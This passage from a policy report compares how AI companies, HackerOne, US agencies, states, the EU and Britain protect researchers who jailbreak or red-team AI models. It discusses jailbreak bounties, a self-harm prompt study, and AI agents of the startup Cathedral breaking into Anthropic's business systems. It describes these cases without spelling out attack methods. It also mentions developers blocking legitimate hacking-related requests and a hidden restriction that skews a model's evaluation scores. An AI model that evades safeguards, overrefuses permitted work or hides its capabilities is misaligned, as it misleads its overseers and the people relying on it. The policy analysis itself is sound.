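The other weakness is scope. Most of the safe harbors in the audit protected people who found traditional security faults, such as a way into another person's account, but not people who got a model to produce hate speech, misinformation or abusive images. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) traces the gap partly to Congress, which has encouraged companies to protect security research but hasn't done the same for AI safety research.

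A researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal one customer's email address has found a security fault. If she instead shows that the chatbot recommends lower salaries to women than to equally qualified men, a security policy probably doesn't protect her, even though the biased advice may affect far more people.

Security teams have a practical reason to limit safe harbors to security research. They can usually reproduce a security fault, repair it and confirm that the repair works. A biased answer may appear in only some conversations, and fixing it may require retraining the model, which is a different team's job. This explains why a company might send the two kinds of report to different people, but not why it would protect only security researchers.

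### What five companies offer

Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, found that leading AI companies had kept fairly tight control of their research programs. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as Johnson quotes it, protects people who test for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and do only what is "minimally required" to prove it exists. Researchers must notify Anthropic before disclosing a flaw, but the company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

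The policy excludes red teaming of Anthropic's models, though the company has sometimes invited it. In August 2024, Anthropic opened an invitation-only program with HackerOne, paying up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous requests. OpenAI's 2024 rules are the most generous of the five toward uninvited testers. They protect "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI's separate security policy excludes jailbreaks.

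Google started a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025. It pays for attacks that make an AI system leak private data or take harmful actions in someone's account, but excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. Google wants users to report those through the product itself, partly because those reports include technical details that its safety teams need. This is a sensible way to collect reports, but it gives researchers no legal protection.

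| Company | Security research | Uninvited tests for harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conditional protection under its disclosure policy | Outside the disclosure policy |
| OpenAI | Legal protection under its disclosure rules | Protection for academic safety research in the 2024 rules; jailbreaks outside its security policy |
| Google | Bounties for AI products since 2025 | Outside the AI bounty; users report through the product |
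| Meta | Safe harbor at Meta's sole discretion in 2024 | Outside the safe harbor in 2024 |
| Microsoft | Bounties for its AI assistants since 2023 | Offensive answers outside the 2023 bounty |

Only OpenAI's 2024 wording explicitly offers protection for safety research that the company didn't invite, and the word "academic" could still exclude journalists and artists. The rows differ in date, and companies can revise these policies at any time, so a researcher should save a copy of the version in force when she starts.

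### HackerOne's standard text

HackerOne works for many companies, so it can spread a common promise among them. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that a company can adopt by changing a setting in its HackerOne program. *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide for companies and researchers, explains how the safe harbor should work.

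The statement covers unintended outputs, safety bypasses, and robustness, which is how well a model handles unusual or hostile inputs. It therefore covers most of what security policies leave out. However, adopting it doesn't change which products are in a program's scope. A company could display the AI safe harbor badge on its HackerOne page while listing only its website as in scope, and the statement wouldn't protect people testing its chatbot.

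Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over it. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). These commitments closely follow the legal half of the 2024 proposal but don't provide a technical safe harbor.

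HackerOne's guide says that a company shouldn't have sole discretion to decide whether research was in good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree, and if they can't, they should consult best practices and standards. This is fairer than letting the company decide, but the guide doesn't appoint anyone to apply those practices and standards. Standards for testing AI models are also much less settled than those for testing websites. For example, researchers disagree about whether to publish the prompts they used.

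HackerOne wants companies to protect all good-faith research that meets the conditions, including testing done before the researcher reports a flaw. Some policies take effect only when a researcher accepts the program's rules, often while submitting a flaw, which leaves her unsure whether her earlier testing is protected. Under HackerOne's guide, a company also can't withdraw the protection retroactively after a disagreement. The guide makes an exception for clear evidence of bad faith, since such research never qualified, and a company determined to fight could argue that the exception applied.

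HackerOne also gives companies a self-interested reason to adopt the statement. Some privacy laws treat authorized and unauthorized access to data differently, so a company that authorized research in advance may find it easier to show that a tester's brief look at customer data wasn't a breach it had to report.

It is harder to tell whether AI developers have been persuaded. The guide names the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the US Postal Service as programs that offer a safe harbor, but it doesn't specify whether any of them chose the AI version. Johnson names no adopters either, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered Johnson's request for comment before publication. HackerOne turns on its older security statement by default for new programs, but companies have to select the AI statement themselves, so wide use of the older statement would reveal little about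 support for the AI one.

### The self-harm study under two policies

Anthropic's disclosure policy wouldn't protect the university team's 10,000 prompts, because it excludes red teaming of models. Even without that exclusion, 9,999 of the prompts might go beyond what is "minimally required", a limit written for security faults, because one bad answer proves that a chatbot can give self-harm instructions. The team needs the other prompts to measure how often the chatbot fails in each language, which is its main finding.

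HackerOne's AI statement would suit the team much better if the developer adopted it and put the chatbot in scope. Asking for self-harm instructions is a test for unintended outputs, and choosing languages with weak safeguards is a test for safety bypasses. The team would keep the instructions in its lab, report the failures to the developer, give it time to respond, and then publish only the failure rates.

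The project's last step would probably fall outside the statement, because training a classifier on the chatbot's answers builds a new tool rather than testing for flaws, even if that tool makes other chatbots safer. The team would still need Anthropic's permission for that step. To protect the whole project, a company would have to waive its training restrictions separately, perhaps only for classifiers that can't generate text.

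The developer's automated systems could also suspend the team's account after a few hundred prompts. Under Longpre and colleagues' draft wording, the team could appeal and expect to get its account back. HackerOne's description of its statement does not include this commitment.

### Criminals posing as researchers

To address companies' worry that a safe harbor would give criminals an excuse, Longpre and colleagues would base protection on people's conduct. A person who asked for weapon instructions, told nobody and kept the answers wouldn't qualify, even if she called herself a researcher. They draw on a 2022 proposal for research on social media, in which Alex Abdo and colleagues argued that a safe harbor with these conditions wouldn't enable any additional misuse.

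Criminals have little to gain from a promise that they won't be sued for breach of contract, and the promise doesn't stop the police from investigating them. A promise not to suspend accounts is riskier, because a criminal may already have harmful instructions by the time a reviewer examines the conduct. A careful criminal could also report a minor flaw to look respectable while keeping a more useful one secret.

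A company could reduce this risk by letting its systems block dangerous answers as usual and promising only not to take away a researcher's account for repeated attempts. She could then measure how well the blocks work without receiving everything she asked for. For subjects such as biological weapons, a company could offer a separate test version. Anthropic did something similar in February 2025, when it let anyone spend a week attacking a demonstration of a new safeguard. More than 300 people took part, and four passed every stage. The results showed how well the demonstration withstood attack but not how safe the ordinary product was, so separate versions can't replace all testing of public ones.

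### Attacks that spread after publication

A published jailbreak can help people who would never have found one themselves. The usual 90 days of confidentiality are supposed to give the company time to fix the flaw first. That period comes from ordinary software, where a company can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update. But a jailbreak may exploit a tendency that runs through the whole model, and slight variations may still work after the company blocks one version. Updating an open-weight model also doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

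This justifies keeping some details secret for longer, but not withholding legal protection. The university team can publish its failure rates without its prompts. If a working attack is too dangerous to release, the researcher can describe the kind of harm and confirm that she has informed the developer. But a company shouldn't be able to keep the details secret indefinitely, because it would then have less reason to fix anything. Under the 2024 draft, the parties would agree on the period of secrecy in advance, which avoids an argument after the researcher has found something embarrassing.

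Without a safe harbor, some attacks would still spread, because cautious researchers sometimes share them only with close contacts. More and more outsiders can then learn about a flaw while the developer remains unaware of it.

### The cost of review

Reviewing researchers' applications takes staff time. If 1,000 people applied each month and each application took an hour to review, a company would need about six full-time reviewers. OpenAI or Google could afford that, but a small developer might not be able to. Longpre and colleagues suspected that some existing access programs were already backlogged because companies had assigned few people to them.

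Letting universities vouch for researchers would shift much of the vetting from the company to the universities, which would have to pay for it. Reviewing only appeals would probably be cheaper, since most researchers never lose an account. A legal safe harbor costs the least, because the company doesn't have to identify anyone until a dispute arises. A small developer could start with the legal promise and an address for appeals, then add advance review if demand justified it.

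### Rights a company can't waive

A company can waive only its own claims, so protection against prosecution has to come from governments. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their legal safe harbor covers only civil liability, and that asking an image or video generator for certain material can be a crime in some places, whatever the purpose. A company's authorization can still matter in a criminal case under the CFAA, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the access was unauthorized.

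A company's promise does not waive anyone else's rights. GitHub warns researchers that it can't authorize tests of other parties' systems. If Anthropic promised not to object to a jailbreak of Claude, a researcher who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, would still have to follow Amazon's terms, which prohibit circumventing safety filters. The owner of a copyrighted novel could still sue a researcher who published long passages that a model had reproduced.

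GitHub offers a partial remedy that AI companies could copy. Before it shares even anonymous details of a researcher's report with an affected company, it tells the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to sue. An AI developer could negotiate similar commitments from the cloud providers that sell its models, so that one safe harbor covers every way of accessing the models.

### Shared flaw reports and a research addendum

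A safe harbor sets out what researchers may do, but not how to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programs that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and protect the people who submit them, and a center to coordinate reports that concern several companies.

The form would record details such as the model's version, the policy it violated, how serious the flaw is and how often it appears. These details matter more for AI than for ordinary software because the same prompt can produce a safe answer one day and a dangerous one the next. The university team could file a single report with its failure rates by language, and the developer could rerun a sample of the prompts to check those rates.

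The coordination center is meant to handle jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Without it, a researcher who found one would have to find the right contact at each company and negotiate a separate confidentiality period with each. If she told only one developer, the others' users would remain exposed. However, a central store of working attacks would be an attractive target for thieves, as METR's experience with attempted break-ins suggests. The center could lower this risk by passing on reports and keeping only summaries.

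Davidson and colleagues proposed a "Research Use" addendum that would put permission for research in the contract itself, so researchers wouldn't have to rely on a separate promise. If companies used the same text, it would especially help anyone comparing several models. Davidson and colleagues found that xAI required disputes to be heard in Texas, while DeepSeek required them to be heard in Hangzhou, so a researcher testing both could have to defend the same experiment under two contracts in two countries.

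Davidson and colleagues would make ethical oversight a condition of a safe harbor. University ethics committees could provide it, but they mainly protect human participants, and a study that only sends prompts to a chatbot has no human participants. A committee might approve such a study without considering how dangerous answers will be handled. The condition would also exclude many journalists and independent researchers. An addendum could allow other evidence of responsible conduct, such as a written plan for storing harmful outputs, and require ethics review only for studies that involve people.

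### Cathedral and the limits of scope

A dispute in October 2026 showed how much people can disagree even about security testing, where the rules are oldest. Cathedral, a security startup that four former Department of Government Efficiency staffers had founded a few months earlier, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program. The agents got in through other companies' sales, HR and IT software, and reached salary information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages.

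Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the company's bug bounty rules. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated the national security implications and hadn't disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to the absolute minimum and followed best practices.

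In Tangermann (2026), *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up. That could be consistent with the 12-hour figure if Cathedral counted only the successful attack.

Both sides' rules are open to dispute. A list of file names might be enough to prove that an intruder could read salary records, but Cathedral could argue that only the contents show how serious the flaw is. The 2024 proposal would require a tester who came across such records to stop, report them and delete her copies. Whether Cathedral met that standard depends on what its agents did after they first saw confidential data, which the two companies' public statements don't establish.

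Anthropic could authorize Cathedral to enter Anthropic's accounts, but perhaps not to attack other companies' software or computers. Neither Anthropic nor Cathedral has publicly named those companies. But a test that excluded their software would have missed the way in, which a real attacker could use without anyone's permission.

If Anthropic alone could decide what counts as good faith, its accusation would be enough to deprive Cathedral of protection. HackerOne's approach would refer the two companies to best practices, which Cathedral says it followed, but a court would still have to decide unless they had agreed on a reviewer. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, could probably afford the lawsuit, but a graduate student in the same position couldn't. A safe harbor meant for people like her should therefore name an independent reviewer before testing starts.

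## Protection for researchers in law and regulation

Only governments can grant researchers immunity from prosecution, block claims by third parties, and override contract clauses that a company wants to keep. So far they have mostly used these powers to help people who study computer security or social media. People who test AI models benefit only where their work fits the same rules.

### The Justice Department's policy on prosecution

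In May 2022 the US Justice Department directed federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. According to the department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, prosecutors must consult its computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If that section advises against a charge, they must inform the deputy attorney general, and sometimes get the deputy's approval, before going ahead. A local prosecutor who misunderstands a researcher's work would therefore have trouble charging her without officials in Washington knowing.

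The policy covers research on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which doesn't clearly include a chatbot that gives self-harm instructions. Another part of the policy helps the university team more, because under it, violating a restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for federal charges. The department's examples of such violations include using a pseudonym where a site forbids it and creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which the researchers in the *Sandvig* case planned to do.

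The research definition matters more for tests of AI agents, because the department still intends to prosecute people who knowingly enter a closed part of a computer, such as another user's email. A researcher who got an agent to open a stranger's messages would also have found an ordinary security flaw, so she could rely on the policy if she avoided harm and used the information to improve security.

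The Justice Department's policy on charging under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has large gaps. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, so a company can still sue. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce state computer crime laws. The department can withdraw the policy, and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a future administration could prosecute a test that the current policy protects.

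HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department had issued no guidance on this by January 2026, when HackerOne published its own safe harbor.

An extension would be easy to write, because prosecutors could treat good-faith tests of a model's behavior like tests of its security, without listing every bad output that researchers may look for. The university team would gain little in practice, since breaking a chatbot's terms probably isn't a federal crime after *Van Buren*. But a university lawyer who has to approve the study may find a sentence naming AI research more persuasive than an argument from case law.

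### Section 1201 and the petition for AI research

Copyright owners can sue people who break Section 1201's ban on bypassing technical locks, and prosecutors can charge those who do so willfully and for profit. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs.

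In 2023 a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes how supporters then tried to widen the request. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (which lobbies for security research) and a group of academics wanted it to include "trustworthiness" research, such as tests for discrimination, copyright infringement and toxic answers. Their wording would have covered programs on any device "on which an AI system operates".

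That phrase alarmed the entertainment industry. The organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs argued that it could cover disc players, and a coalition of creative industry groups said it might reach "any computer under the sun". They were mainly worried about piracy of films and games, and narrower wording might have satisfied some of them.

The register, Shira Perlmutter, dealt with that problem by narrowing the proposal herself. She considered an exemption only for generative AI systems that people use over the internet, because the research that supporters cited mostly concerned online services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, and they had given no example of Section 1201 obstructing anyone who tested a downloaded model.

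Perlmutter accepted that the research was probably lawful under copyright law, which is normally one of the harder things for petitioners to show. But they also had to show that Section 1201 was impeding the research, and they failed to do so. Researchers had complained about account requirements, query limits, and suspensions. She attributed these problems to the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't have changed; Midjourney, for example, wouldn't have had to restore Reid Southen's account.

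She also thought the research was unlikely to violate Section 1201. For the section to apply, a lock has to control access to a copyrighted work, and the Office couldn't tell which work a person reaches by getting past a chatbot's safeguards. Nobody had settled whether copyright protects AI models, and users of an online service may never access the model itself. The DVD and Blu-ray licensors, who opposed the petition, had similarly argued that getting around a safeguard "does not provide any more or less access to the underlying copyrighted work".

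In October 2024, Perlmutter recommended denying the exemption, and the final rule left it out. But her reasoning was more favorable to researchers than the result, which may explain the title of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. If prompting a hosted chatbot doesn't violate Section 1201, testers don't need an exemption to do it, and a researcher sued under that section could cite Perlmutter's reasoning, though a court wouldn't have to accept it. The Office also called the evidence about which works were involved thin, and it didn't decide how Section 1201 applies to removing the safeguards from a downloaded model.

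According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption modeled on the one for security research. The Justice Department's computer crime section also backed protection for AI research. Perlmutter stressed that she wasn't judging whether the research was worthwhile, and suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help.

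Petitioners could try again in the current review, with new evidence. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets December 7, 2026 as the deadline for supporters' first comments, and any new exemption would begin in October 2027. The Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and grouped them into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) describes six of the classes, on subjects such as captioning, smart TVs, video games and repair. None of the six concerns AI safety research, so any renewed petition would have to be in one of the other four.

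The Copyright Office intends to renew the exemption for security research, along with two exemptions for academics who analyze large collections of films or books. In a passage Gayed quotes, the Office confirmed that these academics may bypass digital locks to compile training data for AI models. Academics at nonprofit institutions therefore have clearer permission to bypass locks to train a model than to test one.

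### State and federal bills

State legislatures have passed several laws on advanced AI, but none was written to protect outside testers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) covers ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io promotes legal protection for people who report security flaws, so it had reason to look hard for such protection in the bills.

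The bills require large developers to do things such as publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. They create no new offense for researchers, but they also have no safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research done with the help of an advanced model. Disclose.io was mainly concerned with people who use a model like Claude to look for weaknesses in a client's network, rather than people who test Claude itself.

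The bills could still make that person's work harder. A developer that has to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the user has permission. Disclose.io calls this an inference and acknowledges that developers refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Most of the bills set the threshold for harm at more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An authorized test comes nowhere near that, but a developer trying to prevent an attack on that scale may restrict the model's hacking capabilities for everyone.

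Connecticut's law has the most useful wording. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that also damages data or systems, so an authorized test doesn't count as one. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states but notes that a developer could still treat the test as misuse and block the user.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks at their own company. It also lets the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The university team could submit a report, but its findings wouldn't qualify because the law covers disasters, not bad advice to one person. Reporting also wouldn't protect anyone's account. New York's RAISE Act, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, has no safe harbor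 for outside testers either.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report dangers or violations at AI companies. A member of a paid red-team network might count as a contractor, but a professor with an ordinary API account wouldn't. The best hope for outside testers is a federal law written for them, because a state can limit what contracts may forbid and whom its own prosecutors charge, but it can't change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

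### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The code's provisions on outside evaluators, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, include an access program and both kinds of safe harbor.

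A company that signs the chapter agrees to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable model on the market. The evaluators also get the model's chain of thought, if there is one, and the version with the fewest safeguards against the risk they are studying. With that version, an evaluator could tell whether a low score reflected the model's real ability or a hidden restriction like those in Claude Fable 5. The company may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission.

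The code also forbids "any legal or technical retaliation" over the testing or the publication of findings. Technical retaliation presumably includes suspending an account. To keep this protection, evaluators must follow the company's public procedure for disclosing flaws, and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. The procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk. By contrast, OpenAI's biology bounty had a nondisclosure agreement that covered even failed attempts.

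Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The safety chapter's lead drafters assumed that its obligations would apply to only about five to 15 companies.

The rule covers the models behind chatbots, but it may not cover the university team. The company selects evaluators using criteria it publishes, and the ban on retaliation seems to protect only those it selects. The code doesn't define an adequate number of evaluators. A company can also refuse access to a model that it considers at least as safe as one already assessed.

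Another difficulty is that the team's subject, self-harm advice from chatbots, is not among the four systemic risks the code names for every signatory to assess. Those are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider other large-scale dangers, including those to public health. The team could argue that self-harm advice from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is one, but a company could disagree and turn the team down.

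The chapter also covers models but not the products built from them. A company could meet its obligations by offering API access, and the team would still have no right to test the app.

Enforcement depends on the European Commission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models were due to start on August 2, 2026. Companies can also show that they comply with the act without following the code. If a company breached the code by closing a researcher's account, she could complain to the Commission's AI Office, but the code gives her no right to sue.

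### The EU's decision against X

The EU has already overridden social media companies' terms for some research. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to let qualifying researchers collect publicly visible data from their services. To qualify, researchers must be studying systemic risks in the EU, keep the data secure and be independent of commercial interests. The rule covers researchers at nonprofit organizations as well as universities.

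X's terms of service prohibited even eligible researchers from gathering public posts themselves, for example by scraping. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined the company €120 million for three breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers through these terms and its process for granting access. X appealed to the EU's General Court. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio condemned the fine as an attack on American technology companies, and other members of the administration also criticized it.

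When X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in the United States, the nonprofit had to defend its research. In Europe, X had to defend its terms to the European Commission, which opened an investigation in December 2023 and took two years to reach a decision. Researchers don't need to hire a lawyer for such an investigation, but they do have to wait for the outcome.

Article 40 applies to chatbots only in limited cases. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, according to OpenAI, which exceeds the threshold for a very large search engine. But the Commission has to designate a service before Article 40 applies to it. The right to collect data covers only what is publicly visible, and a chatbot's answers usually go to one person. Grok is a partial exception because it also replies to public posts on X, where researchers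 can study its replies like any other post.

Another part of Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data. If the Commission designated ChatGPT, these researchers might ask how often its users receive harmful answers about self-harm, which no outside test can measure. But they would be studying past conversations, so the rule still wouldn't entitle the university team to send its 10,000 prompts.

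### Britain's proposed defense

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime. It has no defense for people trying to find flaws and get them fixed. The CyberUp Campaign, a coalition from the security industry, wants Parliament to add one. Under its proposal, a court would weigh the benefit of the research against the harm, and consider whether the researcher acted proportionately, with honest intentions and with enough competence.

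Ministers resisted earlier attempts to add a defense, partly because they feared that criminals would use it as an excuse. In December 2025, however, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at how to protect researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. His statement did not itself change the law.

A defense would give researchers only limited protection, because police could still search a researcher's home and take her computers, and she might have to wait until trial to show that she had met the conditions. The test of competence could also favor security professionals over people like Southen, who found Midjourney's problem because he knew films.

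It is also unclear whether the university team would need the defense. Under the act, that depends on whether the team had consent for "access of the kind in question". A developer that gives the team an account has consented to prompts in general, but a prosecutor could argue that it never consented to jailbreaks. If Parliament protected only research on security vulnerabilities, the team might face that argument and be unable to use the defense.

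Britain has addressed one narrow kind of AI test more directly. Creating sexual images of children is a crime there, even to check whether a model's safeguards prevent it, and no company can give permission. In November 2025 the government proposed letting designated AI developers and child protection organizations run these tests legally. The case for government action is clear, because without it the people best qualified to check a model could commit a serious offense by doing so. Limiting the exemption to designated testers also keeps offenders from using it as cover, though it lets the government decide who can test.

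### How the designs compare

| Design | Example | What it stops | Value to the university team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors' policy | US Justice Department, 2022 | Federal charges, while the policy lasts | Mainly reassurance |
| Exemption from a statute | Section 1201 | Claims and charges over bypassing locks | Small, since prompting probably isn't covered |
| Defense in court | UK proposal | Conviction, but not investigation | Depends on whether it goes beyond security flaws |
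| Duty to give access | EU code of practice | Refusal of access and retaliation | Large, if the developer accepts the team |
| Ban on certain clauses | Decision against X | Use of the terms to bar research | Removes the breach, but perhaps not the risk of suspension |

The measures that are easiest to adopt help the university team least, because they protect against prosecution. The team was never likely to go to prison and was much more likely to lose its account. A department can change its policy on when to bring criminal charges without a vote in Congress, and companies lose nothing by it because they can still sue researchers and suspend their accounts. The security industry supports such policies, and much of the opposition to protecting researchers from criminal law comes from people who worry about hackers or piracy.

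Congress could void standard contract terms that forbid good-faith testing, as it did for terms that restrict customer reviews in the Consumer Review Fairness Act. Developers could reasonably object to a ban that was too broad, because they use the same terms to act against criminals and copying. A legislature could meet part of that objection by leaving the terms in force for everyone except researchers who follow set conditions. But a developer could still close a researcher's account unless the law also prohibited retaliation.

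Only a duty to give access, combined with a ban on retaliation, would let the team finish its study. This is also the most intrusive design, because a company would have to serve people it distrusts and perhaps give them a version of its model with weaker safeguards. The EU code makes the duty acceptable to companies by letting them pick the evaluators, which is also the main weakness of voluntary access programs.

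Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators rather than platforms decide which researchers may see non-public data, after checking each applicant's independence, funding and security arrangements. A similar system for AI could approve the university team over a developer's objection and still reject someone who only claimed to be a researcher. Regulators would need enough expert staff to decide before the model changed. They would also need to admit researchers without an institution, because Article 40 requires vetted researchers to belong to a research organization, which would have excluded Southen.
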